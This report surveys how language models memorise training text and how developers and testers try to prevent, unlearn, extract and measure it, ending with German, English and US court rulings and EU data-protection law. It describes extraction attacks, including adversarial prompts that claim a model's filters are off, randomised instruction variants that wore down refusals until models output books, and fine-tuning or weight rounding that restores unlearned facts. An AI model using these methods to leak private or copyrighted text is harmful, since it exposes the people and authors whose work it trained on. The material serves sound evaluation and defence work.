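Each extra copy of a passage makes a model more likely to memorise it, so developers try to remove duplicates before training. Exact copies are easy to find with an index like the one Nasr and colleagues built, but near-copies are harder to find. Some repetition is also deliberate. Google's training mixture for Gemma 2 included some documents up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times.

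Cleaning the data also has limits. Google filtered Gemma 2's training data to remove certain personal information and make recitation less likely. Yet in *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) detected memorisation in every Gemma model that Google had trained by ordinary methods. The rate has fallen with each generation, which they attribute to changes in the models' design and training.

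Another approach is to skip some tokens when calculating the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token. If training skips every fourth token of a passage, the model still receives that token as context but is never trained to predict it. To reproduce the next 50 tokens, it would have to guess about 12 of them. If it guessed each correctly half the time, it would reproduce all 50 about once in 4,000 attempts. Training has to skip the same tokens in every copy of the passage, or the model will learn all of them from the different copies. Even then, the model is still trained to predict the other three-quarters, so it might produce a near-verbatim copy.

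A developer can also filter unwanted tokens from the training data, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes for harmful knowledge. This keeps more of each document than discarding all of it, but the developer has to know in advance what to look for.

### A limit on what one passage can teach

Differential privacy doesn't require the developer to identify sensitive text. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the result. Suppose two collections, D and D′, are identical except that D′ lacks one piece. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

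P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

In differentially private training, smaller values of ε and δ set a tighter limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the model. The limit also applies to anything people later do with the model, including fine-tuning and attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it is especially valuable for open-weight models.

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, has a billion weights and was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. At each training step, the software works out how each sequence of text would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. The noise helps hide any one sequence's contribution. Google used about 518,000 sequences per step so that the model could still learn what they had in common.

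VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a ten-digit number appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would give the number in reply to some prompt with a probability of one in 10 billion. Training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most e² (about 7.4) times its original value plus δ, or about one in 1.2 billion.

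Repetition quickly weakens this protection, because Google's guarantee covers each copy of a sequence separately. If the number were in seven sequences, the limit would rise to about one in 7,000. With twelve, it would exceed 100 per cent and the guarantee would offer no protection. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to a phone number on an obscure page than to a novel with hundreds of copies online, while output filters are better suited to the novel.

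Sinha and colleagues ran the standard 50-token test on about a million of VaultGemma's training passages. No output matched the original text exactly or came within 10 per cent of it. If the true rate had been three in a million, a random sample of that size would still have produced no matches about one time in 20. The test covers one way of prompting the model, but the result is consistent with the privacy guarantee.

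VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. The table gives their scores on three standard tests, along with those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

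Google describes VaultGemma as roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of claims in each model's writing that were correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 per cent and Gemma 3 1B averaged 50.4 per cent. Some of this gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than from VaultGemma's differentially private training.

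This method is likely to produce a model with weak general knowledge. When information appears in only one document, the training software can't distinguish a useful fact from a secret, so it limits how well the model can learn either.

Developers can use less computation by applying differential privacy only during later fine-tuning, for instance on customers' conversations. Sinha and colleagues warn that this does not protect text the model memorised during initial training, so calling such a model "private" could mislead people.

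### Removal and suppression

Unlearning is supposed to avoid these drawbacks by changing an existing model. Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers use the word for two goals: removing the effect of particular training data on the weights, and suppressing certain output.

Unlearning research has had two goals that are easily confused. Early researchers worked mainly on models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and looked for ways to remove one person's data without retraining. With models that write text, researchers also began using unlearning to control the text they produce. Achieving one goal doesn't guarantee the other, since a model retrained without a phone number can still produce it by chance, and a model that never recites a text may still have memorised it.

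Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits, but they doubt it will ever be enough for full legal compliance. Their distinction between forgetting text and not outputting it also helps in judging unlearning methods, because most train a model to change its outputs but are presented as ways to make it forget.

### Raising the loss

One common method reverses ordinary training for the text the model should forget:

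1. The developer collects the text to forget and a sample of text the model should still handle well.
2. The software measures the model's loss on both. For each token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.
3. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the text to forget while keeping it low on the rest.
4. It repeats this until the model stops producing the unwanted text.

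The software is therefore trying to minimise

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ sets how strongly to push. The trouble is that loss has no upper limit. It is about 0.1 when the model gives the right token a 90 per cent probability and 13.8 when the probability is one in a million, and it can keep rising after that. If the developer doesn't stop in time, the process damages abilities that have nothing to do with the text.

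王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, describes a model tested by a team at Hefei University of Technology. After applying an existing unlearning method to the model, the team asked it which city a person lived in, and it repeated one word over and over. It gave the same word when asked the colour of someone's hair in a photograph. A test that only counted leaked secrets would have given this broken model an excellent score.

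Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version. It compares the model with a copy from before unlearning and makes smaller updates once the unwanted answer is much less likely than in that copy.

### Editing chosen weights

The Hefei team's own method, SMFA, is meant to limit the damage by changing only some of the weights. The team first fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the private data, and records how the weights change. They then fine-tune it on a small amount of knowledge it should keep, and record those changes too. Where the two sets conflict and the forgetting change is relatively large, the software discards that change, then adds the remaining forgetting changes to the original model.

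王 reports that SMFA struck a good balance between forgetting and keeping other abilities in two models that handle both images and text, and made the specified details harder for the team to extract. But the method teaches the model to decline, and fine-tuning has undone that kind of training in other models. The team acknowledges that "I don't know" may only be a learned refusal.

Precise edits are difficult because a model doesn't store each fact in its own place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling this neuron to remove knowledge of hacking might damage answers about the Bible.

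Individual facts are also spread across many neurons. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), for 15 of the 18 facts tested, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact. When they interfered with the neurons behind the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead. A successful edit can therefore replace a true statement about someone with a false one.

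### Asking the question differently

On 1 December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* reported that researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. It is the average result across eight kinds of adversarial prompt for one unlearning method, RMU, on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers used each kind of prompt for 40 questions about two invented authors.

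The researchers fine-tuned a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so that they could control what it knew, then used four methods to make it forget two of the authors. A second language model wrote prompts to recover the answers and revised those that failed. Some prompts claimed an academic purpose, some told the model that its filters were off, and others presented the question as an encyclopedia entry to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak.

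The table compares the leaks with "forget quality", a standard score based on ordinary questions. A score near 1 means the model behaves much like one that never trained on the two authors.

| Method | What it does | Forget quality | Leaks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | Penalises the forgotten answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Uses a simpler form of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
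| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirects internal activity on the forgotten text | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The headline figure comes from RMU, which also had the worst score on the ordinary test and so seemed the least successful method to begin with. SimNPO's result is more revealing, because it scored almost perfectly on that test and still leaked in three-quarters of the attacks. The form of the question also mattered, with multiple-choice prompts working 45 to 70 per cent of the time, while asking RMU's model to complete a text worked 95 per cent of the time.

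The percentages are probably too high, though it is hard to say by how much. A person checked ten replies and found that the automatic verdict was right in seven. In one of the mistakes, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, but the scoring model still gave the reply 0.739. Some correct answers could also be guesses. The paper's main example is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name.

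Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for a model that had never trained on the two authors, which would have measured the effect of guessing. But some replies are too specific to be guesses. After NPO, the model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. Some of the text therefore survived, though the exact leak rate is uncertain.

When the researchers translated the questions into seven languages without any adversarial wording, only 2.95 per cent of the replies leaked. This low rate doesn't show that translation is safe, because they used a different measure and the untreated model might have done badly in those languages too. Microsoft's announcement of the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), concludes only that information can look forgotten without being hard to recover.

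Inference, like rephrasing, can get round unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can sometimes work out a deleted fact from related facts that remain. This is more of a problem for personal details than for passages from a novel, which nobody could deduce word for word.

### Retraining briefly and rounding the weights

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can test unlearning more rigorously, as long as the fine-tuning doesn't teach the model the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) therefore argues that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible.

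According to 新智元, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models in 2024 on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain those answers, so the models must have kept them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites several later studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning defeated current unlearning methods.

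Reducing a model's numerical precision can also undo unlearning, without any training. Hosting companies often round weights to save memory, and a weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. Methods designed to protect a model's other abilities may be particularly vulnerable, because they change the weights only slightly. A developer should therefore repeat its tests on the rounded version if that is what customers will use.

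### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to a model's weights can examine its internals as well as what it writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about hacking. They concluded that most of the training methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

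The usual test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. 新智元 reports that some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent on it, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

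The models suppressed answers in two main ways. In some, text about computer security acted rather like a hidden trigger, disrupting the model's internal calculations. In others, including those treated with NPO, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was then suppressed near the output. In models treated with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling a single shift in internal activity raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the answers.

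*Suppression is not Deletion* reached a similar result for programming knowledge. It tested four unlearning methods on code models and found that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still distinguish outdated code from current code. This is weaker evidence than a model producing the answer, since the classifiers may have learned part of the distinction from their training examples.

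These studies tested facts, and memorised passages may behave differently. A model could appear to have forgotten a passage that it can still reproduce. Suppose it gives every correct token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 99 per cent, and unlearning lowers this to 80 per cent. The probability of producing the whole suffix falls from 61 per cent to about one in 70,000. But the correct token is still the most likely one at every step, so the model would reproduce the suffix perfectly with the temperature set to zero.

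### The evidence in favour of unlearning

Unlearning changes how models answer ordinary questions. In the Massachusetts and Microsoft study, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO kept forget quality above 0.9 when the model had to forget 20 authors, and its general performance stayed fairly steady. Two methods that added material to the prompt without changing the weights scored 0.006 or less on the same task. In ordinary use, a model treated with one of the better methods may be much safer than an untreated one.

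Defenders of unlearning can also argue that the attacks prove less than they seem to. Some tests supply information to the model, and others count lucky guesses as retained knowledge. Multiple-choice tests can overstate or understate what a model retains, and *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that they may miss what it writes when it answers freely. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, found no standard test that reliably separates forgetting from suppression. This weakens some of the evidence against unlearning, but it also means that a good test result can't confirm that the data are gone.

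The fairest test would compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. If the same attacks recovered no more from the unlearned model than from the retrained one, that would be good evidence of removal. Researchers can run this test on a small model trained on text about invented authors. Retraining a large production model is expensive, and a developer that had done it could use the retrained model and would not need unlearning.

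### Have developers used it after a report?

The published accounts of the leaks from ChatGPT and of the memorised books describe filters and a retired model, but none mentions unlearning. A developer could still have unlearned a text without announcing it, and outsiders would notice only that some prompts had stopped working. Mireshghallah and Li report that people can stop xAI from training on their data in future, but can't have data it has already used removed from its models.

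A developer responding to a report has good reasons to prefer a filter to unlearning. The developer can quickly withdraw a filter that blocks too much, but has to retest an unlearned model before releasing it. Given the results so far, the developer also couldn't honestly promise that unlearning had removed the text.

A reported passage is easiest to remove before the developer trains its next model. Developers regularly train new models anyway, so leaving the passage and its copies out of the training data adds little work beyond finding them. For a hosted model, the output filter then has to block the passage only until the developer retires the old version.

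## How can anyone check whether a fix worked?

A thorough retest of a reported leak has six steps, each harder than the one before.

| Step | What a clean result supports | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the reported prompt | The known prompt no longer works | Any user's |
| Try close variants | The fix covers more than one prompt | Any user's |
| Try unrelated routes | No practical prompt works, among those tried | Any user's |
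| Turn off the filters | No practical prompt works, even without filters | The developer's, or open weights |
| Fine-tune the model | Weakly, that the data are no longer in the weights | A fine-tuning service, or open weights |
| Compare with a model that never saw the text | The data are no longer in the weights | Usually the developer's |

If the model produces a long memorised passage at any step, the text is still in the weights.

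### How many attempts are enough?

The tester should send the reported prompt many times, with the model and settings named in the report. If the old version is still available, the tester should run the same test on it, because a test that extracts nothing from the unfixed model can't show that the fix worked. Repetition helps only if the answers vary, so at temperature zero a tester learns little more from 3,000 identical requests than from one.

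If each attempt leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of producing a leak, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. So if 3,000 attempts produce none, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 0.1 per cent. For any large number of attempts n, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

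That limit may still be too high for a popular product. If p is one in a million, a test of 3,000 attempts will miss the leak 99.7 per cent of the time, but 100 million such queries would leak the text about 100 times.

The result also applies only to the mix of prompts tested. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 leaks every time and the others never do. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would probably miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly.

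Showing that a fix has made leaks rarer takes more attempts than detecting a leak. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that if a leak has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each attempt, about 300 attempts leave a 5 per cent risk of missing it. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1 per cent takes about 100,000 attempts. At that probability, 3,000 attempts would produce three leaks on average, but one or five would be unsurprising.

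### Variants and unrelated routes

A tester should first try variants that a narrow fix would miss, such as the repeated pairs of tokens that got past OpenAI's filter for single repeated tokens. The tester should also ask for passages that the original report didn't mention, in case the developer has blocked only the reported ones. Whoever reported the flaw could hold back a few working prompts until the developer declares the fix finished. The developer would have fewer examples to work from, but couldn't tailor the fix to the withheld prompts.

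Software can produce thousands of variants of an instruction. Ahmed and colleagues used a program to overcome refusals in their book experiments by randomly changing the instruction, for instance by shuffling words or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. In the Harry Potter runs, overcoming refusals took 258 versions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, so a tester who had stopped at 1,000 would have found no leak in GPT-4.1.

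Even thousands of variants test only one way of extracting the text. In *CoRTeC* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the column headings and first few characters of a well-known public data file, and it reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly. When they instead supplied ten rows from random places in the file, it failed all 25 attempts to complete the next row. The opening of the file appears in many tutorials, which probably explains the difference. The 25 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 11 per cent.

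The standard test, which prompts a model with the opening of a document, can extract less training text than giving the model no prompt or a single common word. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three models whose training data are public. In three of four pairings of a model with a training collection, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with these minimal prompts as with document openings. For OLMo 3 32B, average near-verbatim recall was 2.5 per cent with no prompt and 0.9 per cent with a document's opening. Most of the reproduced text was harmless material that appears many times online, such as software licences.

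Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times higher with document openings than with everyday sentences, so a retest based on typical user questions would greatly understate what an attacker could get.

Diffusion language models need a different test because they can fill gaps anywhere in a text, as well as continue it. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models on known documents, then showed them 50 tokens from each 100-token passage. The models reproduced up to three times as many passages word for word when those tokens came from both ends as when they came from the opening. A further round of fine-tuning did not eliminate the memorisation.

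### Calculating the risk for one passage

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p directly, without sending thousands of prompts. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, propose judging a passage by how many attempts an attacker would need. For a chance c of extracting it at least once, the number is

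n ≥ ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

In one example, Pythia 12B had a 16.2 per cent chance of completing a passage exactly, so an attacker would need 17 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. The standard test takes the most likely token at every step. It missed this passage because the correct token was only the second most likely at one point, and the output departed from the original there.

A developer could be misled in the same way after a fix. A small change to the weights might make one correct token the second most likely instead of the most likely. The standard test would then show that the fix had worked, even though the model still produced the passage one time in six.

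The standard test can greatly understate the risk across a whole collection. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from its training data and extracted 1.3 per cent with the standard test. With unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04 per cent. But the standard test can also overstate the risk if the developer strictly limits queries, because an attacker who wanted to be 99.9 per cent sure of extracting each passage would need more than 169 attempts per email to reach 1.3 per cent.

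To check that these were not lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails the model had not seen. The model had at least a 90 per cent chance of reproducing an email at least once in 500,000 attempts for 0.3 per cent of the unseen emails and 4.4 per cent of those from its training data.

Exact matching misses another part of the risk. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Cooper and colleagues found that counting two slightly different versions as well raised this to 35.8 per cent. Nobody can check every near-copy, because there are over a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The true risk is at least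 this total. Measuring near-verbatim copying is especially important when retesting an output filter, because such filters often let slightly altered copies through.

### Looking behind the filters

Only the developer can turn off the filters on a hosted model. If the model outputs the passage with the filters off, the product may still be safe to use, but its safety depends on the filters.

The developer should also test the model as it was before alignment training, because ordinary tests on the finished ChatGPT missed most of what it had memorised.

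The next step is to fine-tune the model on several sets of examples that don't include the target passages. This test matters most when a developer claims to have deleted a text, because fine-tuning has restored knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove.

The most convincing comparison is with a model retrained without the passage or its near-copies. If no such model exists, the tester can compare the passage with similar ones that the same model never saw. Cooper and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test. They score each passage by how likely the model is to produce it, then calculate

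(1 + unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all unseen passages)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the target, the target had only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first without being memorised. The unseen passages must resemble the target in source, format and length. They must also contain no text the model has seen, which is hard to ensure because new books can quote old ones. The researchers used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as unseen text, but had to remove its repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

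This comparison can show that a fix failed, but a low score doesn't show that the text is gone.

### Ruling out false matches

At every step, the tester has to distinguish memorised text from a chance match. The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, according to Cooper. But even a long run of spaces or consecutive numbers will match something in any large collection of text, so Nasr and colleagues also required the matched text to be varied enough that a chance match was very unlikely.

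The prompt can also produce a false match. Cooper and colleagues used an automated search to find a short prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same search also found a prompt for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method couldn't show that it had.

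Phone numbers and addresses are too short for the 50-token rule, so testers have to look them up. In the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, 85.8 per cent of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information had details that also appeared in the researchers' collection of web text. The model may have invented the details in the other outputs, or the collection may have lacked them.

A before-and-after comparison should use the same collection of text both times. Nasr and colleagues searched 9 terabytes and calculated that a 200-gigabyte sample would have revealed less than a fifth of the leaks they found. Someone who repeated their study with the smaller collection might conclude that OpenAI had fixed most of the problem, even if nothing had changed.

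### Estimating what nobody has found yet

If a retest still finds leaks, the tester will want to know how many more there are. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, so they mark some fish, release them, and see how many in a second catch have marks. This method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised passages far more often than others.

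Nasr and colleagues instead used the Good–Turing method, which relies on how many passages have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next find is new ≈ passages found once ÷ total finds

About 93 per cent of the passages leaked by ChatGPT appeared once and 4 per cent twice. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the model produced 9,300 passages once, 400 twice and 300 three times. Passages found only once would then account for 9,300 of the 11,000 finds, so the next find would have about an 85 per cent chance of being new. To look further ahead, a program can simulate the next find, update the counts and repeat.

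The projection is usually too low when few memorised sequences have been found. From a billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output, it predicted about 3.6 million distinct sequences. After generating 500 times as much text, the researchers found over 30 million.

Small samples can even rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct memorised text than GPT-Neo 6B, but its new finds slowed sooner and GPT-Neo overtook it. A developer comparing a model before and after a fix could make the same mistake. The method also covers only text that the chosen attack can extract, and if the retest finds nothing, the method has no data to use.

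### What developers publish about memorisation

Developers could publish extraction rates with every new model. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues described these rates as a routine part of technical reports on new models, citing the reports for Google's Gemini and Gemma and Meta's Llama.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says Google filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation" and to remove certain personal information, but it gives no extraction rate or other measurement of whether this worked. Google turned off the safety filters for its safety tests, as it should for a memorisation test, but the policies it describes for those tests concern harmful content, such as hate speech and dangerous instructions. Google may have measured memorisation without publishing the result, and one report can't show what other developers do.

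Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can fill part of this gap by calculating the probability that it will generate any passage they choose. They can't reliably estimate an overall rate, because Google DeepMind describes the training data only in general terms. Google also distributes smaller versions with rounded weights, which need their own tests.

### What a fix notice should say

In a useful fix notice, the developer would define "fixed" and list the affected models and products, with the date of each change. The developer would also explain whether it had changed a filter, the model's training or the data, and whether older copies remained exposed. Any test results should include the number of attempts, the kinds of prompt, the settings and the rule for counting a match.

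Such a notice could be short. A developer might write that it added an output filter to its website and API on 4 March and left the weights unchanged. It might also report that the prompt in question leaked text in 31 of 1,000 attempts before the change and in none of 3,000 afterwards.

The public record of the ChatGPT leak is much less clear, since even the date of the first filter must be inferred from outsiders' tests. The retest of the book extractions is also hard to use because Ahmed and colleagues didn't name the companies or give numbers, so book authors can't tell which companies' models still reproduced books.

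OpenAI's November 2026 account of its defences for hidden reasoning is considerably better because it describes what changed and gives attack success rates. But the rates are for two different models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't isolate the effect of the new defences.

Developers have a good reason to keep some details private, since knowing a filter's exact rule would help people evade it. They could still publish the test results without the prompts. They could also give the person who reported the flaw temporary access to the unfiltered model, so that someone outside the company could confirm the results.

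## Does the law distinguish blocked text from deleted text?

A developer that blocks a memorised text but leaves it in the weights may still be breaking the law. A good output filter may be enough if only the text that users receive counts, but not if storing the copy is itself unlawful. Courts in Germany, England and the United States have reached different conclusions, partly because they had different evidence.

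### Song lyrics in the weights

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The court held that a model that has memorised a lyric contains a copy of it.

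Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the words of each song, without a web search, and received recognisable parts of all nine, often mixed with invented lines. OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers by testing prompts repeatedly and setting up versions of the chatbot as "experts" in lyrics. It presented a riddle of 13 questions, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs, to show how a user can steer a model. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA because GEMA's own questions were so much simpler. It also found the lyrics too long and complex for the chatbot to have produced them by chance.

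OpenAI argued that its models contain no identifiable set of data that embodies a lyric. But copyright law covers any physical recording of a work that people can perceive, even if they need technical help to do so. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information through the file. The court did not need to establish how memorisation works or where in the model the lyrics were.

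LG München I added that a copy exists even if perceiving it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. On that view, a model with a perfect output filter would still contain an unlawful copy. The court did not need this point to reach its result, since simple questions had been enough to produce the lyrics, and it acknowledged disagreement in a legal commentary.

EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. The court accepted that this exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but not copies that remain in the finished model, because those serve no further analysis. It added that the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers can't prevent memorisation. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction"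 and undermined the exception. The objection is strongest against the court's point about preventing memorisation, because that could affect training on works that nobody has shown a model to recite.

The court banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, in the chatbot's answers. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that developers may need to combine filters with licences or retraining. A filter could satisfy the ban on answers, but on the court's reasoning, the ban on copies in the model requires a licence or a model that doesn't contain the lyrics. OpenAI told the court that unlearning specific content was not yet possible, which is consistent with the poor results of unlearning in tests.

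OpenAI also asked for at least six months to comply. The court refused because OpenAI had known about the infringements for over a year and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months. The court considered retraining a realistic response to a complaint, though it may be impossible within a 90-day disclosure window.

The ruling is not final. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de, reported on 31 July 2026 that the appeal was continuing. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce each ban if it provides €200,000 as security.

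### A filter added after the lawsuit

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026 (LG München I, 2026). GEMA had entered the original lyrics, title and style of six songs, in 338 attempts, and selected the results that most clearly resembled the originals. Suno said it now had filters that reliably stopped users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA replied that these filters did not exist when it sued and addressed only the output, not the memorisation.

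The court banned Suno from storing the songs as model parameters in Germany, so Suno's filters did not prevent an order against the model itself. Moving the servers abroad probably wouldn't satisfy the court either, because it also banned Suno from making the songs available in Germany by offering such a model there. The ruling wasn't final when laut.de reported it.

### London and California

A week before the OpenAI ruling in Munich, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them.

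Getty argued that training had involved copying, which made the finished model unlawful to import into Britain. It did not argue that the weights contained its pictures. It had also dropped its claim about the model's output, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The court therefore never had to decide what would follow if someone extracted a stored photograph. The judge did accept that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, so a claimant who could prove memorisation might do better. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

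American courts ask whether copying is fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found the training fair. The authors did not claim that infringing text had reached any user, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. Alsup compared the software to Google's limits on how much of a book people can see in its book search. He wrote that the authors would have had a different case if users had received infringing text.

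Alsup treated the filter as a reason to allow the training, whereas in the Munich case even a perfect filter might not have helped. The evidence in *Bartz* predates the experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet output almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. No appeal court reviewed Alsup's reasoning, because Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion after he ruled that its library of pirated books was not fair use.

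Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Even with prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books from Meta's Llama models, experts could not get more than about 50 words from any of them. Chhabria stressed that he was ruling on the plaintiffs' evidence, which was weak on harm to the market for their books. His decision is a poor guide to how a court would treat a novel like *1984*, which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost completely.

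In Munich, Suno relied on both American decisions, and the court had to consider training in the United States. The court nevertheless banned Suno from copying the songs there for training.

The next important American ruling may come in the news organisations' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Rijo, all sides asked the judge on 4 September 2026 to decide it without a trial. The publishers allege four separate acts of copying: acquiring their articles, training on them, retrieving them to answer a question and reproducing them in answers. OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT rarely recites articles is relevant mainly to the last. In one set of tests, more than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 works contained no verbatim recitation. When the publishers' experts did extract text with adversarial prompts, they recovered on average less than 4.4 per cent of a work. These figures could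 persuade a court that the product is safe for publishers without settling whether the weights contain copies.

### When is a model anonymous?

Data protection law is concerned more with whether someone could obtain a person's details from a model than with whether the model contains a copy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

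This test resembles the claim that no practical prompt can extract the text, but it also covers attacks on the weights. A filter can therefore help a developer that keeps its weights private, but it does much less for an open-weight model. An extraction report is also strong evidence against anonymity. For example, the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT was so cheap that it would be hard to argue that nobody was reasonably likely to use it.

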